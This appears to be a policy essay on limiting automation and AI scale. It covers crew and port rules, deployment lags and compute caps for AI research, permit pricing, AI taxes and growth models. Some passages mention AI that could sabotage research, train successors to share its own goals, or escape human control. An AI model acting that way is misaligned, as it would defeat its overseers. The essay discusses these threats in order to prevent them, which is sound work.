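American freight trains once had crews of four or five, and most now have two. In April 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued a rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains. A railway that wanted to use a one-person crew had to assess the risks and, in most cases, get special approval. Supporters pointed to the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, where a runaway oil train with a single operator killed 47 people in 2013. But Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the disaster. When the FRA first proposed a crew rule in 2016, it said it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe.

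Economists know more about the savings from smaller crews. John Bitzan and Theodore Keeler studied the period from 1983 to 1997, when railways eliminated the caboose (the crew's wagon at the back of the train) and the jobs of the people who rode in it. They estimated that this lowered a typical railway's costs by 5 to 8%. A rule that kept those jobs would have cost about that much each year, and nobody has managed to measure the safety benefit.

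Dockworkers have won the most explicit limits on automation. The International Longshoremen's Association, whose members work at ports from Maine to Texas, went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. In February 2025, its members ratified a contract that runs until September 2030. It bans fully automated terminals and equipment and ties the introduction of semi-automated equipment to job guarantees.

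The ban may cost employers less than it appears to. A 2018 McKinsey survey found that automated ports had cut operating expenses by 15 to 35%, but their productivity had fallen by 7 to 15%. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. If better AI changes this, the same ban will cost employers much more.

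Two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach, where a different union's contract allows automation, had automated by the mid-2010s, and studies have reached different conclusions about the effect on workers. A 2022 study commissioned by the employers' association found that paid hours there had risen by 31.5% since 2015, more than twice as fast as at the neighbouring terminals. A study for the union in the same year found that automation had eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year at the two terminals in 2020 and 2021. Both could be right, because cargo moved to the automated terminals while each container needed less labour.

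For trucks, the dispute is over whether to require a driver at all. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human operator in every self-driving vehicle over 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2025, the AMERICA DRIVES Act, would override state rules that require a person on board. If railways had to keep two people on a train while trucks ran with none, some freight would probably move from rail to road.

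The company Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. Two weeks later, at the request of the truck's manufacturer, it put an observer back in the driver's seat. This would have satisfied a law requiring a person in the cab, even though the observer did not drive.

### Laws on AI since 2025

Newer laws also reserve some decisions for people. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary, a decision that a licensed clinician must make. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists may still use it for paperwork. Illinois also barred community colleges from replacing a course's teacher with AI. These laws limit what AI may do in a given job but not how much AI anyone runs, and they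 are too recent for much to be known about their effects.

Lawmakers have found it harder to limit automation in ordinary management. In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

Hollywood's writers won a minimum headcount by contract rather than by law. Their 2023 contract set the smallest number of writers a studio could employ on many television series and barred studios from treating AI as a writer. A headcount is easier to check than the share of a script written by AI, but it does not determine whether people or AI write the lines.

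### Why AI research is different

In most industries, giving too much work to AI mainly affects the firm and its customers. When an AI company gives too much of its own research to AI, the result is recursive self-improvement, so controlling this work affects how fast AI improves everywhere else. A rule limiting the share of this research done by AI would also apply to only the handful of companies that train leading models.

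Banning all AI assistance would be extreme. Amodei notes that companies have for years used AI for routine tasks such as speeding up the mathematics on their chips and writing code that filters data. At the other end of the range, models might design their own successors without anyone understanding the process. Amodei wants a principled line between these two kinds of use.

In 2024, a group of international scientists suggested a rule that no AI system could improve itself or another without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Researchers at an AI company may start thousands of experiments that their agents have designed, and pressing a button to start each batch would satisfy the rule's wording.

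A deployment lag restricts the AI itself, so no one has to determine how much a person contributed. Under a lag of X months, a company may use a model for research only if it is at least X months old, or no more capable than one the company had X months ago. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait is a short lag. A freeze instead sets a level of ability above which no model may do research, however old it is.

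Lifland and colleagues suggest a lag of nine months. They expect it to delay the point at which AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. Companies would probably also release models to the public before using them in their own laboratories, which would give society a better view of what was coming. The lag would have the greatest effect if AI sped up research dramatically, so anyone who doubts that this will happen has little reason to oppose the rule.

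Short lags delay progress much less. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted would postpone it by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain a year or two.

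The details of a lag determine how easily a company could get around it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting the clock when the company gives an auditor a hash of the model, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights that changes if any weight changes. Until the wait ended, the company could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would be 10 days at first and could rise to 90, since some problems, such as those that appear when many agents work together, take longer to find. An auditor could end the wait early in an emergency, for example if a harmful model were already causing damage and the new one could stop it.

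The company could continue training during the wait. annawang chose this because blocking further training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing and would let better algorithms accumulate unused in the meantime.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes letting companies use only publicly released models for internal research. From late February to late September 2026, the models Anthropic used internally scored on average about five points higher on a capability index than its public ones. Brinton accepts that closing this gap would not slow AI enough by itself. The rule could also push a company to release a risky model early so that its own staff could use it.

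### Lags and caps on research compute

One alternative to a lag is a cap on the share of compute that goes to research. Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, compared the two in November 2026, partly in reply to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who preferred to block internal use of new models. They slightly preferred the cap but thought it very possible that they would change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately while the lag has larger long-term and structural benefits. If one proved much easier to pass, they would push for that one.

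A formula for research progress helps to show why. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this version, which comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes both people and AI. The 15% cap in the earlier example would cut research compute 4.3-fold. If labour stays the same, progress slows to 4.3^(−0.45), or about 52%, of its former speed, however capable AI is.

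The effect of a lag depends on how much better the newest model is than the newest permitted one. The table uses invented multipliers to show this. Today, the newest model makes research staff twice as productive and the permitted one makes them 1.5 times as productive. Later, the newest makes them 100 times as productive and the permitted one 5 times.

| Rule | Speed of progress today | Speed of progress later |
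|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 100% |
| Cap on research compute | 52% | 52% |
| Lag | 85% | 19% |
| Both | 44% | 10% |

The lag slows progress only a little at first, but much more once AI does most of the research, which is when a slowdown would be most valuable. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, a nine-month lag likewise allows faster progress than compute limits at lower levels of AI ability and slower progress at higher ones. The table probably understates how much the cap would slow progress, because AIs doing research also need compute and a cap would reduce their number.

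The two rules also rest on different beliefs about what drives progress. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the company had good reason to expand its research compute as AI made its staff more productive, and that AI's share falls below 50% after accounting for this. If Tadepalli is right, limits on compute better deserve the credit they already get, and a lag would slow today's research less than METR's figure suggests.

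Neither a lag nor a freeze limits how many copies of a model a company can run. At the growth rates assumed earlier, a company under a freeze could have 12 times as many AI researchers after one year by running more copies of the permitted model. Extra copies of an older model would not fully replace a better one, and every copy would need compute for its experiments. A freeze combined with a cap on research compute would leave a much smaller gap than a freeze alone.

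Enforcing a lag also requires many of the same measures as enforcing a compute cap. Lifland explains that auditors would have to look for hidden chips, confirm that no internal job ran a restricted model, and monitor the boundary between customers and staff. A company could release a new model, let an outside account use it for research, and bring the results inside. It could also rent a rival's newest model, which its own lag would not cover.

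Auditors would then have to judge which activities count as AI research. Lifland and colleagues think this is feasible with some practice. They would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

### Signatures, relocation and protected jobs

A human signature on a decision may be weak evidence that a person reviewed it. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used software to help deny more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, whereas spending five minutes on each claim would have taken about 25,000 hours, or the full working time of about 70 doctors over those two months.

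Lawmakers can require more than a person's signature on an AI's decision. In December 2023, the European Union's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally makes the decision. The score then falls under the EU's restrictions on decisions made solely by machines. A regulator could also set a minimum review time or plant mistakes to see whether reviewers catch them. American airport security already tests its screeners this way, by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans.

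A rule of this kind would also limit the amount of work AI does. At 400 lines an hour, reading the software firm's 90,000 lines would take 225 hours a month, which its engineers could easily manage. If AI wrote a hundred times as much, reading it would take 22,500 hours a month, almost three times what the whole staff works. The firm would have to hire reviewers or release less. Serious review would therefore cap the scale of AI use, and the cap would loosen only as people found better ways to check the work. Companies would press hard for permission to let AI do the checking.

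Work can also move to places without the rule. This is a small problem for trains and docks, although some cargo could go through foreign ports. Illinois can protect patients in Illinois wherever the chatbot's servers are. Software is much harder to regulate this way, since a firm that had to write half its code by hand would compete with foreign firms that did not have to. The rule would have to cover the software people buy as well as how firms write it, and a customer cannot tell from a program whether a person or an AI wrote it.

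The main fear about limiting AI's share of AI research is that China would carry on without limits. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up even if the United States halted completely, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and using American algorithms. If China came close, the US government could lift the limit. Parrack adds that the American advantage in compute matters more than a few months of research. The United States could therefore tolerate a temporary lag, but not necessarily a permanent one.

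The think tank IFP is more cautious. In a 2026 report, it argued that nobody yet understands well how much automated research would accelerate AI, and that governments should not decide lightly to slow progress. It still favoured some preparation, partly because a public backlash might otherwise lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on data centres. A lag affecting a few laboratories would be far narrower than such a ban.

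Delegation limits also protect the people who already do the work. Firemen had shoveled coal on steam locomotives, and railways kept them on diesels for years, until a 1963 arbitration award let the railways eliminate most of the posts. Licensed therapists gain from a law that bars their cheapest competitor, whether or not it protects patients. A group that benefits from a rule will defend it long after it has stopped serving its purpose, and customers pay higher prices as a result.

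Employers can sometimes pay workers to give up a rule that reserves jobs for people. In 1960, shipping companies on the American west coast agreed to pay about $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for dockworkers in return for the freedom to bring in new machines. If the rule is a law, it could also expire automatically unless legislators renewed it. But some jobs are worth reserving for people even if AI does them better. For example, a soldier's ability to refuse an unlawful order is valuable to everyone else, and no payment to soldiers would replace it.

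In AI research, a freeze would mostly hurt the leading companies, because only those whose models had passed the permitted level would lose anything. The others could catch up. A lag applied to each company's own models would slow leaders and followers alike and leave their order roughly unchanged.

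## What would limits on scale cost?

Rules that reserve jobs for people raise prices for customers, and a cap on how much AI anyone may run would do the same. If companies wanted more AI than the cap allowed, those willing to pay the most would get the AI workers. The others would hire people or leave the work undone.

### What a permit price measures

Suppose one AI worker costs $10,000 a year to run, or about $5 per hour of a normal working year. That is within the range Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5. At that price companies want 10 million AI workers, and each $5,000 increase in the price reduces the number they want by 1 million. A cap of 6 million raises the price to $30,000. An AI worker still costs $10,000 to run, so companies will pay up to $20,000 a year for a permit to run one.

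The permit price measures the net value of the next AI worker the cap rules out. Some company would have gained $30,000 from that worker and spent $10,000 running it, so the economy loses $20,000. The other AI workers ruled out would have been worth less, and the average loss is $10,000 each, or $40 billion a year for all 4 million.

| Cap on AI workers | Price of one for a year | Permit price | Permit income | Value lost each year |
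|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (10 million) | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 8 million | $20,000 | $10,000 | $80 billion | $10 billion |
| 6 million | $30,000 | $20,000 | $120 billion | $40 billion |
| 2 million | $50,000 | $40,000 | $80 billion | $160 billion |

The loss grows with the square of the number of AI workers removed, so removing 8 million causes 16 times the loss of removing 2 million. This is because a mild cap rules out only the least valuable uses, and further cuts rule out increasingly valuable ones.

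Under the cap of 6 million, users lose $160 billion a year, because they give up the $40 billion and pay $120 billion more for the AI workers they still have. The $120 billion goes to whoever receives the permits. A government could sell the permits and return the money to citizens, as in Plan A, where a robot permit costs about $200,000. It could also give them away. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, note that many large carbon trading schemes, including those of the European Union, China and California, hand out free allowances to keep firms from moving abroad. AI companies with free permits might earn more under a cap than without one, and would then have a reason to defend it.

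Chip makers would lose sales. Under the assumptions used earlier for OpenAI, 4 million AI workers need about 310,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $12 billion at $40,000 each.

These yearly figures leave out growth, which a cap would also slow.

### Tools or agents

The economist Tobias Sytsma estimated the effect on growth for RAND, an American research organisation. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compared two extreme futures that start from the same economy in 2025 and run to 2045. In the "Tool World", AI only assists people. In the "Agent World", it can replace them, both in ordinary jobs and in research. The two worlds produce output as follows:

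Tool World: output = capital^0.35 × (technology × people)^0.65

Agent World: output = capital^0.35 × (technology × (people + ω × AI agents))^0.65

Here ω (omega) is the number of people whose work one agent can do, which Sytsma varied from 1 to 10. The number of agents depends on how much compute the country has bought and how many agents each unit can support. In both worlds, technology improves faster when more researchers work on it, although new ideas get harder to find. An AI tool adds between 10% and 90% to a human researcher's output, while an agent can replace 1 to 20 researchers.

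Nobody knows the right values for many of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

| | Average growth a year | Median growth a year | Average size of the economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

A few explosive runs raise the averages for the Agent World. If each world grew at its median rate for 20 years, the Agent World's economy would end up about 1.65 times as large as the Tool World's, compared with 3.6 times using the averages. In 2% of the runs, the Agent World grew slightly more slowly than the Tool World because it had too few agents and they were inefficient.

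The gap between the worlds depended most on how many agents a unit of compute could support, followed by the share of output spent on compute. Together they determined the number of agents, which a scale cap would limit. Across the runs, 1% more agents was associated with roughly 0.03 percentage points more growth a year. If that relationship held for a cap, cutting the number of agents by 10% would lower growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year.

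The gains were also concentrated among countries that handed nearly all their research to agents. Where agents made up more than 90% of researchers, the Agent World grew more than 15 points a year faster by 2045, but it gained little where they made up less than a quarter. A delegation limit that kept people in half of all research posts would therefore give up most of the gain in this model. It would also rule out the runs in which one country could pull ahead of its rivals most quickly.

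### Why the gap is an upper bound

Sytsma designed the Agent World to show the most that autonomous AI could add. In it, agents are safe and do what people want, displacing workers causes no disruption, any agent can take over any job, and there is no explicit limit on electricity. If any of these assumptions is wrong, limiting delegation would cost less than the gap suggests.

The Tool World is also stricter than any limit governments are seriously discussing. It forbids AI to work alone in any job for 20 years, while the proposals would reserve a few occupations for people or slow AI research. Its tools raise output only by helping researchers, so a program that halves a nurse's paperwork adds nothing directly. Yet Sytsma cites studies in which AI tools raised productivity by 14 to 60% in various occupations.

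One choice works in the other direction. The comparison stops in 2045, when the gap between the two economies is still widening.

Sytsma also calculated how large the other benefits of the Tool World, such as greater safety, would have to be to make up for its lower output. For a planner who cares little about risk, they would have to be worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP. For a very cautious planner, they would have to be worth only 1.2 times, because such a planner gives less weight to the small chance of enormous riches. Counting the years after 2045 raises the range to 2.4–7.7 times.

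If losing control of AI would be as bad as losing 100 years of present output, keeping AI as a tool up to 2045 would be worth the cost if it lowered the chance of that loss by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. Over the longer period, the reduction might have to be as large as 7.7 points. Sytsma considers the figures up to 2045 a fairly low bar when the alternative might be a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the chance of losing control is one in a thousand would reject the limit, while someone who thinks it is one in ten might accept it.

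Delay would also be costly. In the median run, having agents able to start multiplying one year earlier was worth about 60% of annual GDP, or about $1.4 trillion per month in the United States. The range was 20% to 380% of annual GDP. If a 60-day waiting period postponed the start by two months, it would cost about $2.8 trillion on the median figure.

### Spending that a cap would put at risk

Some of the cost would come sooner, because companies are already paying for the data centres that would run these agents. Large technology companies had spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure by July 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*). By late October, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. Of this, $1.3 trillion is for leases that have yet to start, some of them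 for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Some of these commitments are unrelated to data centres, such as Alphabet's and Amazon's content deals.

A limit of fourfold growth a year would leave nearly every planned data centre in use. A freeze at today's level would be much harsher, because a company might have to pay rent for decades on data centres that it could not fill with chips. Companies whose chips were already running could charge more for their use. Meta, which has more than $800 billion in commitments, a bit under half of it in leases that have not begun, would probably do worse than a rival that had built earlier.

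Adding investors' losses to the lost output would count the same loss twice, since a data centre is valuable only because of the work it will do. The investors' losses still matter, because a sudden fall in the value of these companies would hurt lenders and pension funds. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of this spending may never pay off, so some of the money may be lost even without limits.

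A government could lower the cost of a cap by announcing it several years ahead, before companies signed more contracts. But the five companies are signing them quickly, and four of them had commitments of about $2.4 trillion in July. Each new lease also gives its holder another reason to oppose a cap.

### Benefits that would arrive later

A cap could also delay benefits that do not appear in company accounts, such as new medicines. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year worldwide. If a larger AI workforce would have found a treatment that prevented a tenth of those deaths, about a million more people would die for each year of delay.

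The delay might be much shorter than the reduction in AI workers suggests. Clinical trials usually take six years or more, mostly because doctors have to recruit patients and wait to see what happens to them. More AI workers could choose better drugs to test, but they could not make patients' diseases progress faster.

Which research went ahead would depend on who could afford permits. An advertising company might outbid a university laboratory whose work was worth more to the public. A government could reserve permits for medicine, but it would then have to check what the chips were used for as well as how many there were.

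### A cap or a tax

A government could instead charge $20,000 a year for each AI worker. In the example, companies would then run 6 million, as under the cap, and the government would collect the same $120 billion.

If the government misjudges demand, a cap still fixes the number of AI workers but leaves the cost uncertain, while a tax does the reverse. Suppose companies turn out to want 14 million AI workers at $10,000 each, instead of 10 million. Under the cap, the number stays at 6 million, the permit price doubles to $40,000, and the value lost rises from $40 billion to $160 billion. Under the tax, the value lost stays at $40 billion, but the number of AI workers rises to 10 million.

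The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) which mistake is worse. When costs and harms change at a steady rate, the advantage of a tax over a cap is:

s² × (c − h) ÷ (2c²)

Here s is the difference between an AI worker's actual value and the value the government expected, so s is $20,000 in the example. The letter c is how much more each further cut costs than the one before it, and h is how much more harm each extra AI worker does than the one before it. If h is larger than c, the result is negative and the cap is better.

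If every AI worker did $20,000 of harm, however many there were, h would be zero and the tax would be $40 billion a year better than the cap. It would allow 4 million more AI workers, which would do $80 billion of harm but save $120 billion in lost value. Suppose instead that AI does no harm until one country has 8 million AI workers, when that country can overpower a rival and cause $1 trillion of damage. The tax would let the country pass that point, while the cap would prevent this at an extra cost of $120 billion.

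A rapid power shift may have such a threshold, which would favour a cap, but the argument is weaker because nobody knows where the threshold is. If it were equally likely to lie anywhere between 5 million and 25 million AI workers, each extra million in that range would add 5 percentage points to the chance of crossing it. Expected harm would then rise in a straight line, which favours a tax.

The case for a cap over a tax is stronger between countries. An army that paid a tax on its AI would be paying its own government, so the tax would not restrain it. A government could also quietly refund the tax to its companies, whereas inspectors could check a cap by counting the companies' chips. A tax is therefore better suited to slowing private companies at home than to a treaty.

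### The token taxes of 2026

American politicians have proposed many AI taxes, but mostly to raise money. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI products and automation. These taxes could make data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours, replace revenue if people lose their jobs, discourage layoffs, or limit AI companies' power. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers are arguing over which tax to adopt before deciding its purpose.

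The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, a House bill, would tax large AI companies on either the value of their tokens or their revenue from AI services, whichever brings in more. The rates would start at 2% and 3% and rise if unemployment went above 5%, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The money would pay for jobs in construction, child care and elder care, and the sponsors also hope to slow automation. Rep. Greg Casar's office argues in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that the tax would save jobs by helping to offset the tax break companies get for automating them.

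A 2% tax would have a small effect. In the example, it would add $200 to the price of a $10,000 AI worker, and companies would run about 40,000 fewer of them out of 10 million. Reaching a cap of 6 million would take a 200% tax, which would triple the price. If efficiency gains cut the price to a third each year, they would offset that tax in a year and a 2% tax in about a week.

Many economists prefer a design that would restrain companies even less. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect taxes on consumption to play the main role once AI has replaced much human labour. They would tax AI services that people buy for themselves, but not AI that businesses use to produce something else. TaxProf Blog gives the example of taxing somebody who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter, but not a firm that uses it to plan an advertising campaign. This avoids discouraging production, but it exempts the uses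 that would add most to a company's or a country's strength. Korinek and Lockwood think that taxing the resources AI systems accumulate may become desirable in the longer term, which would be closer to a limit on scale.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax of the same kind, which the provider would pay at the point of sale in the customer's country, so countries without AI companies could collect revenue. The cloud company running the model would count the tokens for the tax office. If the count could not be verified, the provider would pay a standard rate based on average use for that type of model. Full access to the model's workings would be a last resort. Auditors cannot yet do the first two steps reliably, partly because some models produce reasoning that the customer never sees.

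A tax at the point of sale would also miss AI that a company runs for itself, because nothing is sold. This includes AI that an AI company uses in its own research. Irwin and colleagues recognise the problem for firms that host open models on their own chips, and suggest an international register of advanced chips.

Some critics oppose special AI taxes altogether. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* warns that a compute tax would slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, argues that governments should not design taxes for outlandish scenarios. He prefers changes that would make sense anyway, such as better tax treatment of worker training. These objections are strongest against a tax that does not make AI safer. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count the danger from rapid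 frontier AI development among the costs that AI shifts onto others. A tax meant to cover that cost would be justified even if it slowed innovation, provided someone could estimate how large the danger was.

### Trading permits for inference

Bornstein and Bedi propose a scheme that looks much more like a scale cap. Companies above a certain size would receive yearly allowances for the electricity they use to run AI for customers. They could sell spare allowances or keep them for later years, and would pay a heavy penalty for exceeding their allowance. Training would be exempt.

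Its purpose is to cut emissions and help smaller companies, which could earn money by selling allowances. The formula for sharing them out reflects this:

allowance = company's output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output means the number of operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the electricity that an efficient company needs for each one. The assistance factor lets the regulator favour some companies, such as those that use clean power. Because allowances depend on output, a company that doubled its AI work would later receive about twice as many. The total could keep growing as long as each operation used little electricity, so the scheme would not cap the size of the AI workforce.

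In one mathematical model, requiring a company to buy an allowance for each operation reduces the number it performs from (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), where a is the cost of an operation, b is the price of its allowance, and k describes how quickly extra operations stop being useful. If k = 1 and an allowance costs three times as much as the operation, the company performs half as many operations. Because the model takes the allowance price as given, a tax of b per operation would have the same effect.

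Two features of the scheme would cause problems in a real scale cap. A company that saved its allowances for three years could run four times as much AI in the fourth, a small version of a compute overhang. The scheme also rewards companies for getting more from each watt. Bornstein and Bedi point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which they believe developed more efficient models because American export controls limited its access to chips. As efficiency improved, a cap on compute would cost less but also restrain companies less.

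### Gains from slowing automation

Slower automation would also partly offset the cost of a cap, because workers need time to learn new jobs and some never do. Irwin and colleagues cite Engels' Pause, the period from about 1790 to 1830 when British output per worker rose quickly but real wages stagnated.

Taxes may also be pushing companies to automate too much. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the effective tax rate on American labour was more than 25%, while the rate on equipment and software was about 5% after the tax cuts of 2017. To reduce its tax bill, a company might replace a worker with a machine that is slightly worse at the job. They calculated that better-balanced taxes would raise employment by about 4%. Lower taxes on wages would remove the same distortion without limiting AI.

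Economists who have studied robot taxes mostly recommend small or temporary ones. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that a government should tax robots while the workers they replace are too old to retrain, and stop once those workers have retired. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning used data on American industrial robots to estimate that the best tax was between 1% and 3.7%. The House bill's 2% falls in that range, but the estimate is for factory robots, which spread much more slowly than AI has.

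This work supports slowing automation a little while people adjust, but not by as much as the example's cap of 6 million, which is equivalent to a 200% tax. Someone who wants a cap that tight has to justify it by the danger AI poses, because the benefit to displaced workers is too small.

### Do cost and need rise together?

A cap seems likely to be expensive when it is needed and cheap otherwise. We can test this with the earlier example of two equal countries. Suppose only one gains an AI workforce, which multiplies its labour on the tasks AI can do by ten, or by two under a cap. The table uses GATE's default for how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back the rest.

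| Share of tasks AI can do | Output the cap gives up, relative to the original economy | Leading country's share of output without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | 57% | 53% |
| 50% | 43% | 62% | 55% |
| 90% | 192% | 77% | 60% |
| 100% | 305% | 82% | 61% |

The cost of a cap rises faster than the need for one. If AI can do 30% of tasks, preventing each percentage point of the shift costs the leading country about 5% of its original output. If AI can do 90%, the figure is about 11%. At the growth rates Moll and Imas expect, a cap would cost little but would also prevent little.

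The cost of a cap and the need for one are less closely linked than the table suggests. Both depend on how productive AI is, but the need also depends on how unevenly countries share it. If both countries gained the same AI workforce, each would still have half of their combined output without a cap. The cap would cost just as much as before without changing the balance between them.

Some dangerous uses, on the other hand, could be banned with almost no loss of output. The message-reading programme in the earlier example would need 625,000 AI clerks, which at $10,000 each would cost about $6 billion a year, or 0.02% of American GDP. A cap of 6 million AI workers would reduce output far more and would not stop the programme, because a government could easily buy a tenth of the permits.

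Governments could also limit the early cost by setting a cap well above today's level and having the permits and records ready before AI became productive enough for the cap to restrict its use. A rising permit price would then be a sign that the cap was becoming expensive and that one side could gain a great deal by breaking it.

The leading country would bear most of the cost, while its rivals would receive much of the protection. In the table's last row, the leader gives up three times its original output and the other country gives up nothing. No government would accept this unless it received a large concession or seriously feared for its own safety.

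A high cost does not by itself show that a cap would be a mistake. Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that a society should gradually adopt a technology that might cause a disaster when it can learn about the danger over time. They also found that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, even though each year of waiting then costs more.
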